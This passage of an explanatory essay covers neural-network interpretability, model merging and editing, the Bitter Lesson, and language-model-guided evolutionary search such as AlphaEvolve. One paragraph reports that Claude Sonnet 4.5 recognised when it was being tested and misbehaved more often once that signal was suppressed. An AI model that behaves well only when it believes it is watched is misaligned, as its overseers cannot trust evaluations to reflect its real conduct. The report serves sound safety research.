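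Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. On this account, most neurons that look polysemantic, meaning that they seem to respond to several unrelated things, began with one idea and extended to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

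The essay also revisits the image network that had seemed most tangled. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After the architecture was improved, with the network's size and training data unchanged, 99–100% were. Cammarata concludes that the neurons had been hard to interpret because of a fault in the network's design, not because concepts were stored in overlapping patterns.

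The 90% comes from preliminary audits. Cammarata warns that it depends on how weak an activation must be for the auditor to ignore it, and on what counts as one function. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and these responses could count as one function or three.

Anthropic's evidence avoids part of this problem because it covers what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron helps the model output "John" (the tool is John the Ripper). A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer.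 This doesn't confirm the 90% figure, because it measures what a neuron contributes on one occasion rather than everything it can contribute.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, tests whether descriptions of neurons can be used to predict when they fire. AI agents experimented on neurons in a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and wrote a short description of each. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

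Some objections concern which inputs and which parts of a network researchers have studied. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, because people most need explanations of surprising behaviour. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, combinations of neurons give better explanations than single neurons. Combinations may matter in language models too, since *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) finds that steering three models with groups of neurons that fire together works better than steering them with sparse autoencoders, and that related concepts reuse the same groups.

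Neurons could also be readable even if the information passing between them is not. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects overlapping patterns in the residual stream (the running list of numbers for each token), where there is more need to save space. Linsefors does not expect them in the neurons, because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference.

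### How much anyone can explain

Describing each part of a network does not by itself explain the whole. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each token while raising the model's error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on added error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

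In Flint's account of design, a system is comprehensible only if a limited amount of glue joins its parts. A network whose 286,000 neurons each had one clear job could still fail this test, because nobody can keep track of that many contributions to a single word. Readable neurons are some evidence against Kumar and colleagues' suspicion that language models are fractured and entangled inside, but they don't rule it out, since a network could still compute the same thing separately in several places.

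Nobody has a good figure for the share of a language model's behaviour that researchers can explain. The closest measurement is for single neurons. When Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, the replacement repaired 73% of the damage it could have repaired. Explanations of whole behaviours cover narrow tasks such as naming state capitals. Even facts are spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them before a model got a fact wrong, although most of the ones they changed represented something related to the fact.

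Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. Anthropic's team had long aimed to decompose networks completely, but Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that it now gives more weight to research that can help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey attributes the change mainly to the urgency of safety work, so the change is only weak evidence that a complete explanation is out of reach.

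### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to make the search produce clear parts from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they removed most of the connections by setting all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so a neuron could exchange information with only a few others. This resembles the penalty on connections that made evolved networks modular, except that it sets a fixed limit.

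For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then deleted as much of each model as they could while leaving it able to do the task. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

One circuit decides whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 units and nine connections, and works as follows:

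1. An early neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. A second neuron is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single.
3. When the quotation has to end, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
4. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the current position, which makes the model produce the matching mark.

Each step has a short, accurate description, and the researchers could account for every connection in the circuit. The four main components also have 32 other connections that this task doesn't use, so they aren't completely separate from the rest of the network.

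Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, compared with 0.1 for one, and a later step treats the higher value as a sign of a list inside a list. But two brackets in 40 tokens average only 0.05, so the researchers predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Jurvetson expected this kind of prediction from designed systems, but the researchers made it by studying a trained one.

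Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand and took about a day to understand each one. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability. The researchers had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the best models. They also acknowledge that capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

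*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights. In sparse models, a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

To get the benefits of a sparse model while keeping an ordinary one, Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model to imitate an existing ordinary model layer by layer, along with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and sent the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other type of quotation mark. A similar change to a signal for colons had a weaker effect. The bridges work between networks with different internal structures, but only because one network was trained to imitate the other. This resembles Jurvetson's exception for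 systems that evolved together.

### Joining separate networks

Researchers can combine large parts of separately trained networks. In *model stitching*, they take the early layers of one network and the late layers of another, freeze both, and train a small connecting layer between them. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak joined image networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. The combined networks were nearly as accurate as the originals. This was often true even when one of the originals had been trained with labels and the other without.

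The networks didn't need a shared ancestor, and nobody had to understand the interface between them, because gradient descent found the translation. But the networks had learned from similar pictures, and the pieces were just all the layers before a chosen point and all the layers after it. Stitching doesn't let an engineer take out a particular ability, such as recognising dogs.

Connecting a vision network to a language model is a harder test, since the two have different structures and learn from different kinds of data. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, froze one of each and trained only a table of weights between them. The table turns the vision network's output into numbers that the language model can take in as if they were words. The language model could then describe pictures and answer questions about them, although it had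 trained only on text.

The result depended on how the vision network had been trained. CLIP, which was trained to match pictures to captions, worked best. A network trained without any language did worst, and tended to convey that a picture showed an animal but not which animal. So the two networks didn't need to be derived from the same network, but it helped if both had been trained with language.

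LLaVA, an influential system from 2023, used the same idea to connect CLIP to a language model with 13 billion parameters. Its first adapter was a table of 1,024 by 5,120 weights, about 5.2 million, or 0.04% of the language model's size. Its developers first trained the adapter alone, then retrained the language model along with it so that the system would follow instructions about pictures. A small adapter is enough to connect two networks, but developers often retrain one of them as well to get the best performance.

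### Averaging networks

Merging is more drastic than stitching, because it combines the weights of two networks into one network of the same size. The simplest method averages each pair of corresponding weights. This usually fails for networks trained separately, because neurons have no fixed order. For example, one network's first neuron may detect horizontal edges and its second vertical edges, while another network has them the other way round. Averaging them gives two neurons that each respond weakly to both kinds of edge. A layer of 512 neurons has more than 10<sup>1166</sup> equivalent orders, so two networks are very unlikely to have the same order by chance.

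Averaging the weights of several networks works when they were recently copied from the same trained network. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) made several copies of one trained network, trained each a little further with different settings, and averaged them. The average was often more accurate than the best single copy and needed no further training.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) showed in *Git Re-Basin* that networks without a common ancestor can sometimes be merged. They reordered one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging their weights. For sufficiently wide image networks trained on a simple task, weighted averages of the two performed about as well as the originals. Merging hurt performance more in narrower networks.

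In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Akiba, Shing and colleagues at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, used evolutionary search to find better recipes for merging models. They combined a Japanese language model with two models trained for mathematics in English. One search set how much of each model to mix into each layer. On a set of mathematics problems in Japanese, the original models scored 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0%, and the merged model scored 52.0%. A second search kept the weights unchanged and selected a path through the layers of the different models. The model produced by this search alone scored 36.4%, and the model produced by both searches together scored 55.2%.

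The merged model combined skills that its parents had separately, and the researchers didn't need to know where in the weights those skills were. But all three parents were retrained copies of the same model, Mistral 7B, so this success also falls within Jurvetson's exception.

| Method | Shared ancestor needed? | Training or search needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stitching layers of two networks | No | A small connecting layer |
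| Connecting vision to language | No, but earlier training on language helps | An adapter, and often the language model too |
| Simple averaging | Yes, in practice | None |
| Averaging after reordering neurons | No, for wide networks with the same layout | None, apart from finding the order |
| Sakana AI's merging | The parents had one | Evolutionary search for the recipe |

Jurvetson's rule therefore holds fairly well for mixing weights directly, but it fails when engineers can train a connector. He assumed that someone would have to understand an interface before using it, but gradient descent trains the connector without that understanding.

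### Changing one fact or behaviour

Jurvetson also expected that engineers could not easily improve the insides of an evolved system. Researchers can now make a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by altering a single table of weights. The method, called ROME, comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It treats the table W as a memory that turns an input pattern k, here standing for the Eiffel Tower, into an output Wk that helps the model recall facts about it. The researchers find an output v that makes the model say "Rome" and change the table to

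W′ = W + (v − Wk) u<sup>T</sup> / (u<sup>T</sup>k)

where u is k adjusted for how often similar patterns occur. Putting k into the new table gives exactly v. But any other pattern q also shifts, by a fraction u<sup>T</sup>q / u<sup>T</sup>k of the full change. If the fraction for the Louvre were 0.05, the Louvre's output would move 5% as far as the Eiffel Tower's did.

Meng and colleagues measured this leakage in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. After an edit, the model gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one in every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the question was reworded. For related subjects whose answers should not have changed, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing.

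Editing a model can have side effects beyond a small loss on neighbouring facts. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) found that edited models often failed to update facts that follow from the new one. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that editing could also damage unrelated skills such as reasoning, especially after many edits.

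A successful edit doesn't prove that the researchers understood what they changed. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the layer where a standard test locates a fact is a poor predictor of which layer is best to edit.

Broader behaviours can be easier to change than single facts. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) trained a copy of GPT-2 on toxic text, then subtracted the resulting weight changes from the original model. The toxic share of its output fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 16.4 to 16.9 on ordinary text.

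Removing knowledge has proved harder. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. They also found that single neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need extra training, so knowing a network's parts is of some use to an engineer.

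How far that control extends is uncertain, because the same change can have different effects at different strengths. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single pattern that produced four different behaviours when added to a model's activations at four strengths. Hewitt also found two patterns that each produced one behaviour alone but an unrelated third when added together. These patterns were trained to have these effects, so they don't show how often such effects occur by accident. But an engineer who has tested two changes separately still has to test them together.

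## Why designed structure and search obstruct each other

The methods for dividing, joining and editing networks all start from a finished system. Jurvetson's doubt about combining design and evolutionary search also concerns the search itself, which may be unable to improve human designs through random changes or to find much within boundaries that people have set.

### Three matching edits

Suppose a program has a function that returns every date as a year, a month and a day. The program would run faster if the function returned the number of days since 1900, because one number is quicker to compare than three. To make this change, a programmer would have to edit the function, the code that sorts records by date and the code that prints the dates. Making only one or two of these edits would break the program.

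Suppose a search changes the program at random, and each of the three edits has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring in any trial. All three occur together with probability (1/1,000)<sup>3</sup>, or once in a billion trials. If each edit raised the score by itself, the search could keep one while looking for the next, and would need at most about 3,000 trials on average.

The same arithmetic applies to living populations. According to *A general multi-scale description of metastable adaptive motion across fitness valleys* (2021), if a change takes L mutations and is harmful until complete, the wait is roughly proportional to 1/(Kμ<sup>L</sup>), where K is the population size and μ is the mutation rate. With a mutation rate of one in 1,000, each extra mutation makes the wait a thousand times longer. *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics* finds a similar power law, in which the number of steps matters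 much more than how harmful the intermediate stages are.

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) contrasts this with human designers, who can make several changes at once and add a part now because a later part will need it. His essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* quantifies evolution's disadvantage. Suppose mutation B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that already have mutation A. If every animal has A, B has about a 10% chance of spreading through the population. If only 1% have A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is about 0.1%. So A usually has to spread first, for some benefit of its own.

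In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested how much such intermediate benefits matter, using small computer programs that copied themselves, mutated and competed. The programs earned energy by performing logic functions, the hardest of which checked whether two inputs matched. When only this function earned energy, none of 50 populations evolved it. When simpler functions also earned energy, populations often evolved it, and no particular simpler function was essential.

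Dividing a program into well-described parts makes some improvements easier for a blind search and others harder. If an edit inside a function leaves its description true, the rest of the program can stay as it is. If an edit changes the description, every piece of code that uses the function may need a matching edit, and a widely used function may be called in hundreds of places. A language model can propose all the matching edits together, so this difficulty applies only to blind mutation. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) adds that a failed test shows only that at least one required part is wrong, and that comparing the failed run with a successful one can narrow down which.

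### Random changes to human-written software

Most software is probably less delicate than the date example suggests. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) copied, deleted or swapped randomly chosen statements in 22 programs, most of them in real use. They made these changes both in source code and in the lower-level instructions that a compiler makes from it, but only in code that the tests ran. On average, 36.8% of the changed versions still passed every test, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

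Weak tests could explain some of this. The real-world programs averaged 43.7%, but their tests ran less than 40% of the code. Four simple sorting programs, whose tests ran every line, averaged 26.7%, so about a quarter is a safer estimate than a third. The researchers also checked 35 harmless changes to one sorting program by hand, and every version still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output, ten had changes to internal values that didn't matter, and six did redundant work.

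Other experiments have produced similar results. In *Deep Mutations have Little Impact* (2024), the computer scientist William Langdon found that over 53% of mutants of an image-processing program compiled and gave identical output. Langdon and Petke report in *Software is Not Fragile* that up to 89% of mutants that compiled ran without error, though they may still have given wrong answers.

Jurvetson's claim that designed systems break easily is therefore too strong if it is about random edits. He may have meant that software fails in situations its designers did not foresee, which these experiments did not test. Schulte and colleagues note that in biology, robustness to mutations and robustness to changes in the environment often have the same causes, but their figures don't establish how a program would handle a strange input.

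A program is also much more likely to survive a change than to be improved by it. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and made 5,000 harmless variants of each program, without using any test that could detect the bugs. Some variants happened to fix bugs, including 12 of the 55 planted ones, but only 207 of the 55,000 variants (about one in 266) fixed any. The easiest bugs to fix needed one small edit, such as deleting a statement or correcting a constant. One bug that no variant fixed was a call to the wrong function, which could be repaired only by supplying both the right function and the right inputs.

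Harmless changes can still help a search indirectly, by moving it to a program that is closer to an improvement. Schulte and colleagues made 250 successive edits to a sorting program of fewer than 200 instructions, and it still passed its tests. In simulations of RNA molecules, *Genotype network intersections promote evolutionary innovation* found that a period of harmless drift sped up later adaptation to a new function. However, a drifting search can't use the score to pick out the harmless edits that will be useful later. *How far can you go?* (2026), a review of protein engineering, predicts that drift will matter little once researchers understand the possibilities well enough to make larger jumps.

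### Changes that never reach the output

When a program absorbs a random change without altering its output, the fitness function can't detect the change. Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, measured how often this happens in evolved programs that calculated Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) through many layers of nested arithmetic. When Langdon replaced an intermediate result with a random number, 99.7% of the test outputs stayed the same.

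This happens because arithmetic loses information. Both 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 give 8, and anything multiplied by zero gives zero, so a later step often gives the same result despite an earlier change. In these programs, the chance that a change would affect the output fell by 18 to 28% with each extra layer. After 20 layers, it was between about 0.1% and 2%.

These programs are an extreme case because they had evolved for 1,000 generations with no size limit, and some had grown to over 100,000 elements. But Langdon's 2024 study found the same effect in human-written code, where changes more than 30 nested functions deep almost never affected the output. If nearly every change leaves the score the same, selection can rarely favor one program over another. Langdon suggests scoring the program closer to where the changes happen. Designed modules with their own tests would allow this, so designed boundaries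 can sometimes make a search more effective.

### Evolving parts inside fixed interfaces

Two readers of Jurvetson's blog proposed drawing such boundaries on purpose. One wanted evolution to work within interfaces designed by people, and accepted that more clarity would leave the search fewer options. The other wanted to evolve specialized parts separately, such as a visual pattern matcher and a language parser, each with fixed input and output formats. Engineers could then reuse the parts and watch what passed between them, and training each part for a narrow job would be faster.

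Jurvetson doubted whether a search confined in this way would achieve enough, and he thought that relaxing the separation a little might help. He had good reason to worry. Suppose engineers build a voice assistant from two parts, one that turns speech into written words and another that reads the words and replies. The text leaves out the speaker's tone, so a sarcastic "great" looks the same as a sincere one. A search that improves only the second part can't recover the tone, however long it runs, and improving the first part won't help if its score counts only correctly written words. If gradient descent trains both parts together and the signal between them can carry more than words, the first part can learn to pass on the tone, but engineers may no longer be able to read the signal.

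Thompson's circuit also shows the drawback of such limits. A rule that every cell must behave as a clocked logic gate would have made the circuit easier to follow, but it would have excluded the solution that evolution found. Other solutions would have remained, because an engineer with a clock could have built a simple digital one. How much an interface harms the result therefore depends on how good the remaining solutions are, which a designer may not know in advance.

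### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He calls these methods "search and learning". He uses "search" to mean looking through possibilities, such as sequences of chess moves, and not training.

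He gives four cases:

- **Chess.** In 1997, a computer that searched very deeply through possible moves beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game were dismayed.
- **Go.** The same thing happened about 20 years later. Programs improved by searching through moves and by playing against themselves.
- **Speech.** In a competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract. Deep learning later relied on human knowledge even less.
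- **Vision.** Deep networks dropped the hand-chosen features of earlier programs and did much better, as in Clune's account.

Sutton sees the same pattern in each case. Built-in knowledge helps at first, which pleases the researchers, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile computation gets cheaper, and a method that can use more of it takes over. He says the two approaches need not conflict in principle, but in practice they compete for researchers' time, and hand-built knowledge makes a system more complicated and less able to use extra computation. Clune expects the manual path to general AI to lose for similar reasons.

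These well-chosen examples come from a short essay that doesn't survey every attempt. Some also relied more on human design than they seem to. IBM's Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov, judged positions with a formula that people had largely designed and tuned by hand.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that Sutton had overlooked where people were still contributing. Successful vision networks use convolution, a hand-designed structure that lets a network recognise an object anywhere in a picture. People also design the rest of the network and how to train it, and they add knowledge to the training data by labelling it. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to say that such systems succeed without human ingenuity, because the ingenuity has moved into designing the networks and preparing their training.

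He also complained that the networks needed far more examples and energy than people do, and warned that computer chips were improving more slowly. The warning was reasonable, but developers later trained much larger systems with great success. His point about ingenuity has held up better, and it is compatible with most of what Sutton says, since Sutton mentions that modern vision networks keep convolution. They disagree mainly about whether choosing a network's structure counts as building in knowledge.

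### Structure that makes a search stronger

Convolution helps because it greatly reduces the number of weights a network has to learn. Suppose a layer takes in a picture of 100 by 100 pixels and produces one number for each pixel. If every output can depend on every pixel, the layer needs 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, weights. A convolution can compute each output from the three-by-three patch around its pixel, using the same nine weights everywhere. This rules out layers that detect an edge one way on the left of the picture and another way on the right, but few of those would be useful.

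The transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, helps in a different way, by letting a computer do far more of the training work in parallel. Earlier networks for text usually processed a passage one word at a time, whereas the transformer, introduced by Google researchers in 2017, processes all the words of a training passage at once. The researchers decided that words would exchange information through attention, but used gradient descent to train the network which words to connect and what information to pass between them.

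A transformer's designers fix the length of the list of numbers that each layer passes on, but they don't decide what the numbers mean. The readers of Jurvetson's blog wanted interfaces whose meaning people had chosen, because only those are readable from the start. Leaving the meaning open gave the search more freedom, but interpretability researchers then had to work out the meaning afterwards.

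Designed structure helps a search if it removes candidates that would have failed or makes good ones easier to reach. It limits the search if it removes candidates that would have scored better than those that remain. One of Brooks's readers described the goal as ruling out incorrect solutions but not correct ones, and added that it is not at all obvious how to do that.

*Genetically improved BarraCUDA* describes an easy case, in which researchers used evolution to speed up BarraCUDA, a human-written program for comparing DNA sequences. Grammatical rules, generated automatically from the original code, ensured that mutants were valid programs and would probably compile. Each generation had 1,000 candidates, and only those that gave the same answers as the original and ran faster could become parents. The rules excluded almost nothing of value, because a program that doesn't compile can't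 run. Even a simple evolutionary search needs choices like these, and *What Does the Study of Evolutionary Algorithms Contribute to the Design Debate?* points out that making one work takes considerable skill.

Other cases are harder to judge. Hillis started his sorting networks with the first 32 comparisons of the best-known designs, which made the search much smaller but also ruled out any shorter network that began differently. The same structure can also help when there is less training data and become a limit when there is more. In 2020, Google researchers tested transformers on images, without most of the assumptions built into convolution. After training on about 1.3 million images, the transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks. After training on about 300 million, they were more accurate. This suggests that networks can learn what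 convolution builds in if they have enough data, as Sutton would expect, but that the built-in knowledge is very useful until then, as Brooks would expect.

People now disagree about which side language models support. The models use enormous amounts of computation, but they learn mainly from text that people wrote. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that this puts a lot of human knowledge into them, and predicted that systems that learn from their own experience would overtake them. If so, language models would be the next example of the losing approach. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that larger scale has kept producing better results, but asks which problems this applies to and what to do about the rest when current methods bring diminishing returns. Sutton's essay doesn't settle these questions, because his examples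 are all problems where more computation did eventually work.

### Whether anyone studies the versions in between

Jurvetson also predicted that nobody would bother to study an evolving AI's intermediate versions, since better ones would soon replace them. This prediction is about people's motives, so it could be wrong even if he is right about the technical obstacles.

The pace of releases fits his prediction. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. Gao and colleagues needed about a day to explain each small circuit, even in models trained to be readable. At that rate, one researcher could explain about 60 circuits in the three months between releases. Published research also tends to describe older models. Cammarata's October 2026 essay is about Qwen3-32B, which came out in April 2025, and its companion paper already used a newer model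 in the same family. But outside researchers can look inside only the models that developers let them download, so this delay is weak evidence of what developers do privately.

Developers sometimes look inside a model before releasing it. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers searched the model's activations for signs that it recognised when it was being tested. When they suppressed some of these signals, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in certain tests. The researchers learned from this that the model's good results depended partly on recognising the tests, which its answers alone might not have revealed. Anthropic still released the model, so the finding doesn't show that a developer would delay a release because of such work.

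Jurvetson was therefore right that nobody would fully explain each version before moving on to the next, but he was wrong to think that nobody would study them. He also underestimated how much of the knowledge carries over. Successive models often have similar structures and training, so software for labelling one model's neurons can be run again on the next. Models can also share faults. The mistake with closing brackets that Gao and colleagues predicted from a sparse model also appeared in ordinary models of similar ability. Old versions, if saved, can help to explain later ones, as when researchers studied an ancestor of Thompson's circuit.

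How much developers study each version also depends on what they need to know before they can use it. One reader of Jurvetson's blog asked how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would regard an evolved machine piloting a passenger plane, and expected verification to be a big hurdle. Jurvetson replied that planes already rely on an evolved system, the human pilot, and that the FAA adds a co-pilot for redundancy. Airlines can use that safeguard without knowing how a pilot's brain works. If regulators and customers accept similar safeguards for AI, developers will have less commercial reason to find out how each version works.

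## Systems that combine design and search

A programmer can make several edits that depend on each other at once, whereas a blind search has to wait for them to occur together by chance. Language-model-guided evolution is an evolutionary search over computer programs in which a language model makes the edits. The model reads some of the better programs and writes a new version, an automatic test scores it, and the search keeps it if it scores well.

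### FunSearch

Google DeepMind published the first well-known system of this kind, FunSearch, in December 2023. One problem it was applied to was picking as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension, without picking three in a line. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points. The largest previously known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

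People wrote most of the program that built these sets. It took the points in order of priority and added each one unless it would complete a line, so every set it produced was valid. The language model rewrote only the short function that assigned the priorities. Even so, *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) reports that FunSearch went through 2 million programs for one related construction, at a cost of $800 to $1,400.

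### AlphaEvolve, step by step

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a more general successor, which can rewrite a whole program instead of one function. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its cycle:

1. A person describes the problem in words, supplies a simple program to start from, and writes an evaluator, which is a program that scores solutions.
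2. The system takes some programs from its archive, which at first holds only the starting program, and puts them into a prompt with the instructions.
3. A language model writes a changed version.
4. The system compiles and runs the new program, and the evaluator scores it.
5. If the program is correct and ranks high enough, it enters the archive. The system then returns to step 2.

The archive keeps several separate populations, or a grid holding the best solution of each type, as in MAP-Elites, so that the search doesn't converge on one approach too early.

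For the hiker who can carry 10 kg, AlphaEvolve would evolve a program that makes packing lists, rather than a single list. The starting program might pack the lightest things first, which gives the book, camera, stove and food, worth 19 points. A language model would probably produce a version that packs the things with the most points per kilogram first, and the heavier one if two are equal. That gives the stove, tent and camera, worth 20 points, which is the best possible load. The earlier search over lists had reached only 19 after two rounds. The new program also works on other rucksacks, but it won't always find the best load, so a good evaluator would test it on many.

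Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. The result that attracted the most attention was a faster way to multiply two four-by-four matrices, or tables of numbers. The standard method takes 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A four-by-four matrix is a two-by-two arrangement of two-by-two blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7, or 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement in 56 years.

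Saving one multiplication in 49 matters more for large matrices, because the method can be used on blocks within blocks, and the percentage saved grows with each level. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, five levels of blocks take about 255 million multiplications (48<sup>5</sup>) instead of about 282 million (49<sup>5</sup>), or 10% fewer.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices using 48 scalar multiplications. It did this by evolving a program that searched for such methods by gradient descent, so one search improved another. Anyone can confirm the result by multiplying out the algebra, but that doesn't explain why 48 multiplications are enough or show whether 47 would be.

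### What AlphaEvolve and its imitators have done since

Researchers soon used AlphaEvolve for parts of larger proofs. In *AI as a research partner*, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) used it to find structures that strengthen known limits on how closely a computer can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), these problems include a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. People had worked out how such a structure would yield a theorem before AlphaEvolve found one.

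Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of the system's first year, describes uses in physics, electricity grids and Google's own computing infrastructure. In *Google DeepMind releases one year results for AlphaEvolve*, Hong reports a 30% cut in errors when detecting DNA variants. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) describes using teams of AI agents to improve quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes.

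When AlphaEvolve appeared, some outsiders doubted the results because only Google DeepMind could run it. In Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, one researcher said she would stay sceptical until a broader community had tested such systems. Open versions have since made that possible. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. A different system with the same name, described in Singh's *CodeEvolve* (2026), rewrote seven slow functions in a large company's software. The new functions ran 15 times as fast on average, though one very large improvement could account for much of that figure. The system beat a single rewrite by a language model on five of the seven functions, so the repeated search usually improved the result.

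Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, used an open version on a puzzle about filling a grid. The aim is to mark as many squares as possible without marking all nine squares where any three rows cross any three columns. Mathematicians had proved that a grid of 11 rows and 21 columns could have at most 116 marked squares, but they didn't know whether 116 was possible. The search found a way to mark 116. It settled three grid sizes like this and gave the first explicit lower limits for 41 others, for less than $30 each.

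Their scoring method shows how much thought can go into an evaluator. Each program produced two grids. The first had to obey the rule and earned a point for each marked square, with the total doubled if it equalled the record and quadrupled if it beat the record. The second could break the rule and earned partial credit for breaking it less often than expected. A program that came close to producing a valid grid could therefore score better than one that did not. Thompson's early circuits received no such partial credit when he scored only whether the output crossed a threshold.

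### The Darwin Gödel Machine

These systems all improve programs for outside tasks, but a program could also improve itself. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any of its own code, including the part that looks for improvements. It makes a change only after proving that the change will increase its expected success.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes earlier attempts at self-improvement. One was EURISKO, by Doug Lenat, who later started Cyc. EURISKO stored its problem-solving rules as code that it could alter and test, but it relied heavily on its user to judge the results and remove unproductive rules.

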